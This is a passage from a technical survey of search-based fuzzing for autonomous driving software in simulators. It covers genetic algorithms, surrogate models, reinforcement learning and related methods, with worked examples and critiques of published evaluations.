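B was the weaker parent, but it supplied the higher speed that makes C dangerous. The usual argument for crossover is that a weak parent can still contribute a useful value. The mutation hurt the search in this case because it removed a collision. Without it, the vehicle in the child (12, 1.5, 16) would have needed 18 m to stop but had only 16 m, so it would have hit the pedestrian at about 4.9 m/s. The loss is temporary, because C is a good scenario to mutate further. If the next mutation shortens its trigger distance from 19 to 17.5 m, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 2.4 m/s.

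Crossover works less well when scenarios contain whole vehicles with routes, because a van that cut across the ego vehicle's path in one scenario may be three streets away from it in another. SimADFuzz, by Yang and colleagues, therefore swaps vehicles whose paths would cross the ego vehicle's in the other scenario. DriveFuzz does not use crossover.

### Selecting on several scores

A single score is awkward when the oracle checks several things. Suppose the ADS also steers away from the pedestrian, and the fuzzer records how close the vehicle comes to the edge of its lane: 0.4 m in A, 0.1 m in B, 0.5 m in C and 0.6 m in D. B is now interesting because the vehicle almost left its lane, but adding the two distances into one score would hide this.

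NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002 that is still the standard choice for such problems, compares scenarios without adding their scores. It uses non-dominated sorting, which groups scenarios into fronts. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A dominates D because D is worse on both distances. Nothing dominates A, B or C, because C came closest to the pedestrian, B came closest to the edge of the lane, and A lies between them on both distances. These three form the first front. NSGA-II then removes them, and the scenarios that no remaining scenario dominates form the second front, which here contains only D.

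The algorithm fills the next population with the fronts in order. If there is room for only two scenarios, it has to choose within the first front, and it picks those with the largest crowding distance. For each score, it sorts the front and divides the gap between each scenario's two neighbours by the range of that score. The crowding distance is the sum of these values over all scores, and scenarios at either end of a score's range get an infinite distance. The fuzzer therefore keeps B and C and drops A, so both kinds of near failure survive into the next generation. Selection on the pedestrian distance alone kept A and C.

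DoppelTest, which runs several copies of Apollo in one scenario, uses NSGA-II with four scores, including the smallest distance between vehicles and the number of different decisions the copies make. NSGA-II helps only if the scores measure different things. With many scores, almost no scenario dominates another, so the selection pressure weakens.

### Local search in AV-Fuzzer and growth in DriveFuzz

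AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm to search the whole range of speeds and manoeuvres for dangerous scenarios. A local fuzzer then tries small variations of the most dangerous ones, on the assumption that some small change is likely to turn a near miss into a collision. When recent scenarios become too similar to each other, the program restarts from new random ones. Its score, called the safety potential, is the distance the vehicle could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. Of the two vehicles compared earlier, both 2 seconds from a stationary obstacle, the one that can stop in time scores $20 - 13.3 = 6.7$ and the other $40 - 43.3 = -3.3$.

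Li and colleagues used AV-Fuzzer to find five types of collision in Apollo, while other techniques found at most two. In one type, Apollo mistook two adjacent vehicles for one and crashed. AV-Fuzzer has become the usual baseline, and later researchers have run it with several versions of Apollo and with InterFuser.

DriveFuzz makes a scenario harder over several cycles. In each cycle, it adds one road user or puddle, creates several variants by mutating the new component or the weather, and runs them. If the oracle reports no failure, DriveFuzz bases the next cycle on the variant with the lowest driving-quality score. After a set number of cycles without a failure, it moves on to another seed scenario. DriveFuzz compares scores only within a cycle, so it may select a variant in which the vehicle drove better than in the parent scenario. Scenarios can therefore become easier from one cycle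 to the next, but the search can also move past a scenario that no single change makes harder.

Kim and colleagues started from 40 seed scenarios, eight each for city streets, highways, interchanges, junctions and roundabouts, and first checked that the ADS could complete each journey with no traffic. A run took 150 seconds on average, so the four simulators they ran in parallel would have completed about 16,000 runs in a week. The researchers found all 34 bugs within that time, 18 of them in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA.

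One of the Autoware bugs shows why such a search needs many runs. The perception module measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the ego vehicle, and the planner ignored the vehicle's size. This did not matter on a straight road, but in a turn the corner of the bumper hit a stationary vehicle. In the variants the researchers examined, the collision occurred only when the obstacle stood between 14.6 and 15.26 m from the ego vehicle's starting point, a window of 66 cm. Behavior Agent had a cruder fault. It looked for obstacles only in its own lane, so at junctions it drove into vehicles in the lane it was entering.

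Besides the map with the dead end, DriveFuzz exposed two faults in CARLA's simulation that looked like driving failures at first. In one run, Autoware steered further and further left to follow a bend, but CARLA did not apply the commands properly and the vehicle hit a building. Only the recorded commands showed that Autoware had tried to turn correctly. CARLA also occasionally gave inconsistent results. Its developers acknowledged both problems.

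The total of 34 bugs includes four missing features. Neither ADS tried to get out of the way when a vehicle or pedestrian ran into it from behind or from the side. Kim and colleagues argue that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 because it has only two scripted vehicles and checks only for collisions between vehicles. They read AV-Fuzzer's code to get this figure and did not run it against DriveFuzz, so the figure compares which bugs the two programs could find in principle and doesn't measure how well they search.

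### Rewarding new behaviour

Distance-based scores measure how dangerous a run was but not whether it differed from earlier ones. ASF measures difference simply, by dividing the road into one-metre squares and keeping a scenario if the ego vehicle drives over a square it has never touched before. Hu and colleagues compared ASF with AV-Fuzzer and random testing on Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL. In 40 runs each, ASF produced two collisions and a near miss, AV-Fuzzer produced one near miss, and random testing produced neither. In one of the collisions, Apollo crossed a double yellow line to get around stopped vehicles and hit a traffic cone, because it had not checked what kind of line it was crossing. Forty runs are far too few to rank the methods, but the fault was real, and Apollo's developers fixed it.

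Two runs can cover the same squares and still differ, for instance if the vehicle brakes hard in only one of them. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) therefore compares the motion itself. It summarises each second of a run by statistics such as the average speed and how much the speed varied. A clustering algorithm sorts these summaries into ten groups of similar behaviour, so a run becomes a sequence of group labels. The distance between two runs is the number of positions at which their labels differ plus the difference in length, divided by the longer length. For the runs AABBCC and AADDCCEE, two labels differ and the second run is two steps longer, so the distance is $(2+2)/8 = 0.5$. BehAVExplor keeps a scenario if its run is more than 0.4 from every stored run, or if the scenario came closer to a violation than its parent did.

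BehAVExplor keeps both dangerous and merely unusual scenarios as seeds, and gives each one an energy that starts at 1 and determines how often the fuzzer picks it. The energy rises when a variant of the seed fails or comes closer to failing, and falls a little with every use. If the energy is above 0.5, the fuzzer makes small changes to the speeds and positions of other vehicles along their routes. Below 0.5, it gives some of the vehicles new routes.

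The energy formula divides the change in closeness to a violation by one minus the behavioural distance between parent and variant. This gives more credit for improvements that come with new behaviour, but it also enlarges the penalty when the variant is further from a violation. A harmless variant that differs strongly from its parent can therefore remove all the parent's energy at once, which discourages the kind of exploration the formula should reward.

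BehAVExplor nonetheless found more kinds of violation than three other methods when Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0, without its perception module, in LGSVL. They used four situations: going straight over a junction, turning left, following a lane and changing lanes. Each fuzzer ran five times per situation, for 12 hours each time, and the researchers sorted the violations into kinds by hand. BehAVExplor found 16 kinds, AV-Fuzzer 12, random testing 10, and SAMOTA, which trains models to predict the outcome of runs, 8. BehAVExplor's lead over AV-Fuzzer was largest at the junction (9.4 kinds per search against 6.8) and small for lane changes (5.6 against 5.2). In a typical fault, Apollo treated a slow vehicle as stationary, did not predict its movement and ran into it.

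A fuzzer can also use the internal state of the ADS to guide its search. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, guiding the search by the obstacles its perception had missed or by which neurons in its networks had been active. They found collisions that resulted from missed obstacles. But recording neuron activity took so long that they had to slow the simulation to a fifth of real time, which uses up much of the testing time that better guidance is supposed to save.

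### Aiming the mutations

All these programs use the results of a run to choose the next parent, but mostly change it at random. SimADFuzz also uses the recorded motion to decide what to change. It replaces vehicles that moved less than 10 m during the run and vehicles that only ever drove away from the ego vehicle. It changes the routes of the other vehicles and creates pedestrians within 20 m of the ego vehicle. NSGA-II then selects scenarios by four scores, one of which comes from a neural network that estimates the probability of a violation.

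Yang and colleagues ran SimADFuzz on InterFuser in CARLA for six hours, with ten pedestrians and two other vehicles per scenario. SimADFuzz found 35 different violations: 20 lane invasions, 11 cases in which the vehicle got stuck and 4 collisions. In one of the collisions, InterFuser detected something moving in the dark, then stopped detecting the pedestrian and did not brake. In the same amount of time, TM-Fuzzer, which manages the traffic around the ego vehicle during the run, found 26 violations, DriveFuzz found 18 and AV-Fuzzer found 3.

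The comparison favours SimADFuzz. Yang and colleagues counted two violations as different if they were more than 10 seconds or 30 metres apart, so the same fault could count many times, and programs that send the ego vehicle to many places had an advantage. SimADFuzz covered 61% of the map, TM-Fuzzer 25%, DriveFuzz 14% and AV-Fuzzer, which never changes the ego vehicle's route, 3%. The programs rank in the same order by violations found as by map coverage. SimADFuzz's learned models also needed 1,000 training scenarios of up to two minutes each, or up to 33 hours of simulated driving, which cannot have fitted into the six hours. A fairer test compared SimADFuzz with a version of itself that selects and mutates scenarios at random. In three hours, the full program found 24 violations and the random version found 14.

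*VioHawk* (2024) describes a fuzzer that uses traffic law to guide its mutations. The fuzzer marks areas of the map that the ego vehicle must not enter at a given moment, such as a junction while the light is red, then changes the scenario in a fixed way to push the vehicle towards them. The evaluation counted how many of 42 known violations by Apollo each tool could reproduce, and VioHawk reproduced at least three times as many as the existing tools. Using a list of known failures avoids having to decide afterwards which failures are different, but a fuzzer can do well on the list and still miss other failures.

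*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser search target, the conflict, which it defines as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near collisions, so a search can collect many different ones before trying to turn any into a crash. The method alternates between two stages.

In the conflict stage, a genetic algorithm scores each scenario by its number of conflicts. It looks for places that the ego vehicle and another vehicle pass more than three but no more than 15 seconds apart, and adjusts the other vehicle's speed by 1 m/s from the start of the run. For example, a vehicle travelling 200 m arrives 1.8 seconds earlier at 11 m/s than at 10 m/s, which may be enough to create a conflict.

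After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts enters the collision stage. Half the time the fuzzer picks the tightest conflict and half the time a random one. It then changes the other vehicle's speed just before the two would meet, for instance with sudden braking by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second. It leaves a conflict alone if the other vehicle is behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, because a collision there would probably be the other driver's fault. The score is

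$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

where $N$ is the number of conflicts, $\Delta t_i$ the time between the two arrivals in conflict $i$, and $\Delta t_{\min}$ the shortest of these times. A scenario with a single conflict of 0.5 seconds scores $2.5 + 2.5 = 5$. If it also contains a conflict of 2 seconds, the average drops and the score is $1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25$. So the collision stage penalises the additional, looser conflicts that the first stage worked to collect, and it would be worth testing whether a sum in place of the average finds more.

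Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL on a straight road with two other vehicles. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 search steps per run. On average, their two-stage method found 310 collisions of 11 types, AV-Fuzzer found 302 of 5 types, and MOSAT found 266 of 9 types. MOSAT, a genetic algorithm that uses several scores and builds its mutations from typical sequences of manoeuvres, found its first collision soonest, after 7 steps against 12. The two-stage method found many more types than AV-Fuzzer, but its lead over MOSAT is uncertain because MOSAT found 10 types in its best run, while the two-stage method found 9 in its worst.

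The conflict stage and the targeted mutations both contributed. Without the conflict stage, the method found 7 types, and when random mutations replaced the targeted ones as well, it found 4. On a whole city map, with the ego vehicle starting at random places, the full method found 13 types, compared with 11 for Legend, which uses a language model to build scenarios from accident reports. The researchers decided what counted as a type by looking at the vehicles' paths and actions, so small differences in these counts mean little.

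### Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI

A separate line of work comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that states requirements mathematically and tries to prove or refute them. Falsification means refuting a requirement by finding a run that breaks it. VerifAI, a toolkit that Tommaso Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues published in 2019, applies falsification to systems that contain neural networks. The tester supplies a Scenic program, a requirement in temporal logic and a connection to a simulator. VerifAI draws a scenario from the program, runs it in the simulator, computes the robustness of the requirement and uses the result to choose the next scenario.

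A fuzzer can also generate scenarios without deriving them from parent scenarios. One of VerifAI's methods, cross-entropy sampling, divides the range of each variable into intervals and makes an interval more likely whenever a draw from it leads to low robustness. Suppose it divides the trigger distance into five intervals, each with a probability of 0.2, and gives new evidence a weight of 0.1. A collision in one interval then raises its probability to $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$ and lowers the others to 0.18. Other methods draw at random or use Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far.

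The toolkit's developers demonstrated it in Webots with a car that approaches a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network detected the cones and estimated their distance, and a simple controller changed lanes when they were near. The car had to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the new lane. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. In one failure it found, the network mistook an orange vehicle for the cones, so the car changed lanes too early.

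A Scenic program assigns a probability to every scenario, so purely random draws from it can also be used to estimate how often the system fails within the family of scenarios the program describes. A genetic algorithm cannot provide this estimate because it keeps returning to dangerous scenarios. The estimate is only as realistic as the probabilities chosen for the program. Chen and colleagues object that such methods need a lot of time for sampling and often produce similar scenarios. The Webots demonstration cannot resolve this objection because its controller was far simpler than Apollo. Fremont and colleagues have since used the approach, however, to choose scenarios for a real test track.

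### Where searches stall

Some mutations have no effect. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a vehicle in the rightmost lane ignores an instruction to move further right. If a mutation replaces "go straight" with "change to the right lane" for that vehicle, the new scenario plays out exactly like the old one and the fuzzer has wasted a run. A filter for impossible scenes does not catch this, because the scene is possible.

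More often, a search stalls because it keeps selecting the scenarios closest to a crash, and their offspring crash in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that AV-Fuzzer's collisions over 100 consecutive steps came in groups descended from common parents, and that every collision in a group was of the same type. Such a search is stuck in a local optimum, a scenario that no small change improves even though quite different ones might be better. Restarting from random scenarios gets it out, but Hu and colleagues found that AV-Fuzzer with its restarts reached new parts of the road hardly faster than random testing.

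Cheng and colleagues ran BehAVExplor with its reward for new behaviour switched off, so that it searched only for violations. In the left-turn situation, this version found 87.8 violations per 12-hour search, compared with 34.4 for random testing. However, it found only 4.6 kinds of violation, compared with 4.8 for random testing. In the other three situations, it also found many more violations than random testing but slightly fewer kinds. With the reward switched on, the left-turn total fell to 78 and the number of kinds rose to 8.

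## Using learned models to choose the next scenario

A statistical model can estimate a scenario's outcome in a fraction of a second, while simulating the scenario may take a minute or more. Some fuzzers therefore train a model on their finished runs, apply it to thousands of candidate scenarios and simulate only the most promising ones. Researchers call such a model a surrogate because it stands in for the simulator.

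The four pedestrian crossings from the genetic algorithm example are enough to fit a very simple surrogate:

$$\text{predicted score} = d - 2.33v + 10$$

This formula reproduces the scores of A, B, C and D. Now consider a crossing with an ego speed of 20 m/s, a walking speed of 1.2 m/s and a trigger distance of 42 m. The vehicle needs 43.3 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 4 m/s, but the formula predicts that it will stop about 5 m short. A fuzzer that relies on the formula would therefore simulate variants of A or C instead, where the vehicle came closer to the pedestrian than 5 m. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but a straight line fitted the training runs perfectly because none was faster than 12 m/s.

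If a surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, the fuzzer wastes one simulation run but uses the result to correct the model. Missing a real failure is worse because the fuzzer skips that scenario and never discovers the error. Some methods therefore also simulate scenarios for which the surrogate's prediction is unreliable.

Outcomes can also change abruptly between similar scenarios. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) describes a case in which the vehicle ahead hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. If the vehicle ahead drives at 4 m/s, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian early enough to brake. If it drives at 2 m/s, the ego vehicle detects the pedestrian late but is moving slowly enough to stop. At 3 m/s, the ego vehicle hits the pedestrian. A smooth model trained on runs at 2 and 4 m/s would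 probably predict that 3 m/s is safe.

### Searching on predicted scores

SAMOTA, which Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, introduced, looks for at least one violation of each of several requirements. It works as follows:

1. It simulates a few varied scenarios and stores them with their scores.
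2. For each requirement that no run has violated yet, it trains surrogates on all stored runs.
3. It runs a genetic algorithm with predicted scores in place of simulated ones.
4. For each of these requirements, it simulates the scenario with the most dangerous prediction and the one with the most uncertain prediction.
5. It takes the most dangerous fifth of the stored scenarios, groups similar ones into clusters and trains a separate local model on each cluster. It searches with each local model and simulates the best candidate.
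6. It stores the new results and returns to step 2.

To measure uncertainty, SAMOTA combines three types of model in step 2. If model $i$ had a training error of $e_i$, its prediction gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_j e_j - e_i}{(k-1)\sum_j e_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of models. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two predictions. Suppose the models predict minimum distances of 1, 3 and 6 m and had errors of 1, 1 and 2. The weights are then 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, the combined prediction is 3 m, and the uncertainty is 5 m. Models of different types tend to disagree outside the range of their training runs, so SAMOTA would have a good chance of simulating the crossing at 20 m/s that the straight line misjudged.

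Ul Haq and colleagues tested Pylot, a modular research ADS, in CARLA, where each scenario took 5 to 10 minutes. The six requirements included keeping to the lane, avoiding pedestrians and reaching the destination in time. In 20 searches of two hours each, SAMOTA found violations of significantly more requirements than random testing or MOSA and FITEST, two genetic algorithms without surrogates. MOSA and FITEST completed only about five generations in two hours and did no better than random testing. SAMOTA completed more than 800, nearly all using predicted scores.

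SAMOTA needs time to collect training runs, so without any stored runs it was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes. Starting with a database of earlier runs removed the delay, but simulating the 587 scenarios in that database would take about 49 hours even at 5 minutes each. SAMOTA's advantage also depends on the goal. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on Apollo 6.0, it found fewer kinds of violation than random testing, probably because it stops targeting a requirement once a single scenario has violated it.

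A learned model can also narrow the search without replacing any simulation. NSGAII-DT (2018) trains a decision tree that divides the scenarios by simple conditions, such as an ego speed above a certain value. It then confines NSGA-II to the regions where failures were common. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a different system, an automated valet that parks the car while a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle. They ran NSGAII-DT and plain NSGA-II ten times each, with five hours per run, which allowed at least 1,000 simulations per search.

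NSGAII-DT initially led on hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs a search has found, here between a small distance and a high impact speed. Plain NSGA-II had caught up by the end, but NSGAII-DT found 2.7 times as many different failures as NSGA-II, compared with 1.8 times in the original experiment. Many of the extra failures may be near copies, because both experiments counted two failures as different if a single input value differed, and NSGAII-DT keeps searching where it has already found failures.

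### Following the gradient in AutoFuzz

AutoFuzz, a fuzzer by Zhong and colleagues, predicts how likely a scenario is to lead to a violation. In its standard setting, a genetic algorithm first runs 500 scenarios to provide training examples. AutoFuzz then trains a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 150 neurons, to separate the scenarios that led to a violation from those that did not. The genetic algorithm proposes new candidates, and AutoFuzz removes those that resemble known violations, ranks the rest with the network, and keeps only the top candidates.

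AutoFuzz changes the less promising of these before simulating them. Let $f(x)$ be the network's estimate for scenario $x$. The gradient of $f$ states how quickly the estimate rises or falls as each value in the scenario changes. AutoFuzz repeatedly moves the scenario a small step in the direction that raises the estimate:

$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The step size $\lambda$ is 1/255, and all values are on a common scale. In the pedestrian example, suppose the trigger distance can vary over 30 m and its gradient is −1.2 when the distance is scaled to run from 0 to 1. One step then shortens the distance by $30 \times 1.2/255 \approx 0.14$ m. AutoFuzz takes up to 255 steps and stops early if the estimate exceeds 0.9 or the next step would bring the scenario too close to a known violation. If a change breaks a rule of the scenario, for example that one vehicle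 must drive at most half as fast as another, AutoFuzz uses linear regression to adjust the change to fit. It then simulates the scenarios, adds the results to the training data and retrains the network.

The gradient shows how the network's prediction changes with the scenario, which may differ from how the ADS behaves. Zhong and colleagues adapted the technique from attacks on neural networks, in which small changes to an input make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. AutoFuzz can accidentally do the same by changing a scenario into one where the network wrongly predicts a crash. Simulating the scenario reveals the mistake, but that run is wasted.

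In CARLA, AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best competing method, depending on the scenario. Zhong and colleagues also tested Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, with the ego vehicle turning left at traffic lights while another vehicle approached and a pedestrian crossed. Eleven values could vary, and each method had 240 simulations. Averaged over six searches, AutoFuzz found 76 distinct violations, a genetic algorithm with surrogates found 51, and AV-Fuzzer found 16.

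The search found collisions caused by faults in two different parts of the software. In one, Apollo detected the pedestrian too late, and in another, it tracked an oncoming truck reliably but planned its speed badly. Comparing totals gives AutoFuzz an advantage over AV-Fuzzer, because only AutoFuzz filters out similar scenarios before running them. The fairer comparison is with the surrogate method that found 51, which had the same filter and also retrained its models. These results are for Apollo 6.0, which dates from 2020, but more recent searches have also found collisions in Apollo 7.0 and 8.

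Zhong and colleagues then used the failures to train a different system, a research network called LBC that steers from camera images. For each of four traffic situations in CARLA, they took 200 scenarios in which LBC had crashed and set half aside for testing. They ran a rule-based controller, which receives the true positions of other road users, on the other half. The controller completed 47 to 91 of these 100 scenarios in each situation. They trained LBC further on about 2,000 camera images from the successful runs, and it then passed 75 to 100 of the 100 test scenarios in each situation.

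The improvement is large, but the test scenarios came from the same four situations as the training scenarios. LBC had also failed all of the test scenarios before the extra training, so the experiment cannot show whether that training caused failures in scenarios that LBC used to pass.

### Looking for near misses inside a passing run

AutoFuzz makes one prediction for a whole scenario, but a long, otherwise uneventful run may contain a single second in which the vehicle nearly crashed. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, which searches for such moments in runs that passed. Its forecaster needs no training because it calculates possible movements from recorded positions, speeds and rates of turn.

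Foresee first selects vehicles that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and pedestrians that came within 50 m. It looks for those whose paths crossed the ego vehicle's path. For the others, it calculates what would have happened if the ego vehicle's speed and rate of turn had been slightly different. An extra rate of turn $\omega$ shifts a vehicle sideways by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\omega\,t^2$$

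after $t$ seconds. At 10 m/s, an extra 0.05 radians per second produces a shift of 1 m in two seconds. A vehicle that passed at a distance of 2.5 m would then pass at 1.5 m, which is inside Foresee's limit of 2 m. Foresee ranks the moments it finds by risk and cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the top ones.

It then makes four variants of each clip by changing the road user closest to the ego vehicle, for instance by replacing a car with another model or giving it a random steering angle. The steering angle can take any value that CARLA accepts, so a neighbouring car may swerve hard into the ego vehicle, although Naziri and Stocco describe the changes as small. Sideways collisions were the most common kind.

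Naziri and Stocco tested InterFuser and TransFuser on 120 routes in one CARLA town, leaving out routes on which the system already failed. They compared Foresee with random selection of clips and with SelfOracle, a failure predictor that learns to reconstruct camera images from ordinary driving. SelfOracle treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar and therefore risky situation. All three methods used the same changes, and each experiment ran three times. With 10-second clips and up to four risky moments per route, the average numbers of collisions were:

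| System | Foresee | SelfOracle | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 94 | 65 | 33 |
| TransFuser | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The combined total is 129% higher than with random selection and 38% higher than with SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. On TransFuser, the difference from random selection was very small compared with the variation between runs.

An exhaustive search that tried every second of every InterFuser run as the centre of a clip found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee found about 40% of the collisions in about a tenth of the time, so it is better suited to a single night of testing than to finding every collision.

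Unlike Foresee, DriveFuzz evaluates and changes whole journeys. Naziri and Stocco ran two rounds of DriveFuzz, then applied Foresee to the scenarios in which DriveFuzz had found no failure. DriveFuzz found 33 failures in InterFuser and 37 in TransFuser, and Foresee found another 31 and 17, respectively. The experiment supports using Foresee after DriveFuzz, but it doesn't show which is better, because Foresee was not run on the scenarios in which DriveFuzz had found failures and the two programs were not compared over equal running times.

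On Apollo 8, Foresee found 21 collisions with fixed objects, 4 sideways collisions and 5 cases in which the vehicle got stuck. When a nearby vehicle entered its lane, Apollo tended to swerve sharply. The controller then overcorrected from side to side until the Apollo vehicle left the lane and hit a wall, pole or bench.

A clip continues the original run only approximately. Foresee saves the location, direction and model of each road user, but Naziri and Stocco do not list speeds or the ADS's internal memory among the saved data. An ADS that has tracked a cyclist for ten seconds may act differently from one that starts with the cyclist already beside it. If a clip produces a failure, developers should therefore reproduce it in the full journey before they try to fix it.

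### Learned links in Causal-Fuzzer

Foresee uses distance to choose which road user to change. Causal-Fuzzer, Tang and colleagues' program, estimates which road users influenced the ego vehicle. It divides the area within 50 m of the ego vehicle into 32 zones, using eight directions and four distances. For each moment of a run, it records which zones contain a vehicle, what the ego vehicle is doing (accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or keeping steady), and whether the ego vehicle or another driver has caused a collision.

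A statistical method called LiNGAM then expresses each of these variables as a weighted sum of others plus noise. A nonzero weight counts as a link, for example from "vehicle at the front right" to "braking", or from "accelerating" to "collision". Causal-Fuzzer keeps a scenario if it causes a violation or its links differ enough from those of earlier scenarios.

Causal-Fuzzer also adds up the weights for the zones that each vehicle occupied. In one example, a vehicle in the oncoming lane had an effect of 0.04 and one in the next lane had an effect of 0.73. Causal-Fuzzer changes each vehicle with a probability equal to its share of the total effect, here 5% and 95%. It does this about half the time and otherwise chooses at random, which limits the damage from a wrong estimate.

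Tang and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL in four traffic situations, with two ten-hour searches for each. Causal-Fuzzer found an average of 98.4 violations per search, compared with 42.4 for DoppelTest, the next-best method. It also found an average of 12.9 different combinations of links leading to a violation, compared with 6.8 for AV-Fuzzer, which came second on this measure. When the researchers replaced the targeted changes with random ones, the averages fell to 52.6 violations and 7.9 combinations. Removing the reward for new links reduced them less, to 71.8 and 11. Choosing the right vehicle to change therefore contributed more than rewarding new links.

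The comparison includes collisions that other drivers caused, so 98.4 is not a count of faults in Apollo. The diversity measure also uses the same links that Causal-Fuzzer tries to collect. Those links may not be causal, because LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, while nearly all the variables here are 0 or 1, and a single run contains few moments of collision from which to estimate a link. The weights appear useful for guiding mutation, but they do not establish why Apollo crashed.

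### Reinforcement learning against random testing

Most of these methods set the other road users' behaviour before a run starts, but reinforcement learning can set it during the run. A program called an agent observes the traffic, chooses an action such as making the vehicle ahead brake, and receives a number called a reward. Over many runs, the agent learns which actions lead to high total rewards.

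Adaptive stress testing, which researchers introduced in 2015 to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses this approach to look for the most probable failure. Its reward for a run is essentially

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t) - \beta m$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$, $m$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure (zero if it failed), and $\beta$ is a large weight. Suppose a pedestrian walks on normally at each of four steps with probability 0.9 and stops suddenly with probability 0.1. A collision that requires one sudden stop at a particular step has a probability of $0.9^3 \times 0.1 = 0.073$, while one that requires two has a probability of 0.008. The agent gets the higher reward for the first.

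Naziri and Stocco note that Koren, Corso and colleagues used tree search and deep reinforcement learning to find collisions of automated vehicles. Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that the basic method tended to find unavoidable collisions and to keep finding the same type, so they added knowledge about driving to the reward. The result also depends on $p$. If the tester overestimates how often pedestrians stop in the road, the "most probable" failure may actually be rare.

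*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, which tries to violate several requirements at once. A test in MORLOT can contain up to 2,500 actions, too long a sequence for an accurate surrogate. MORLOT uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it updates the entry:

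$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the weight of future rewards. If the old value is 2, the reward is 0.5, the best value in the next state is 4, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new value is $2 + 0.1(0.5 + 3.6 - 2) = 2.21$. In the original experiment, MORLOT detected significantly more violations than random testing.

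Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated it with the same ADS, the 2021 version of TransFuser, on the same three CARLA routes. In the original program, they found a setting that switched the collision and lane sensors off for random testing. The program then registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero, and in most collisions it stopped just above zero. For MORLOT, the program set the distance to the failure threshold whenever a sensor reported a violation. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing both ways, with 20 searches of four hours per method and route. The average numbers of violations were:

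| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors off, the figures matched the original results. With the sensors on, MORLOT had no significant advantage in how many requirements it violated or how quickly it violated them. The earlier advantage came from how the program counted collisions.

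MORLOT had little chance to learn because its table stored 19 measurements, such as positions and speeds, as exact values, so speeds of 10.01 and 10.02 m/s belonged to different states. Almost every step added a new state to the table, and the agent rarely met one for which it already had an estimate. MORLOT also spent much of its time pursuing collisions with fixed objects. These collisions never occurred, but closeness to the objects earned high rewards.

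Giamattei and colleagues then tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network and can therefore treat similar states alike. They gave it one goal, a collision with the vehicle ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. The reward was one divided by the distance, plus a large bonus for a collision, and on the left turn the agent learned to keep the vehicles close together without making them collide.

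The successes were also repetitive. The agent mostly learned to drive the vehicle ahead into a roadside obstacle, so that its tail blocked the ego vehicle's lane. TransFuser's failure to avoid the tail is a real weakness, but further examples of it add little after the first few.

### Scenarios proposed by language models

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with no knowledge of traffic, but a large language model was trained on text that includes many accounts of accidents, so it can propose situations that no earlier run contained. Among the tools already mentioned, Legend applies such a model to accident reports and SLaFE applies one to traffic laws.

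A plausible description can still produce a useless test. If a model proposes that a child runs out from behind a parked van, a program has to check that the output is in a format the simulator accepts and then apply the usual filter for impossible scenes. After the run, it should check that the van hid the child and that the child reached the road. Otherwise, the ego vehicle could pass only because the child got stuck behind the van.

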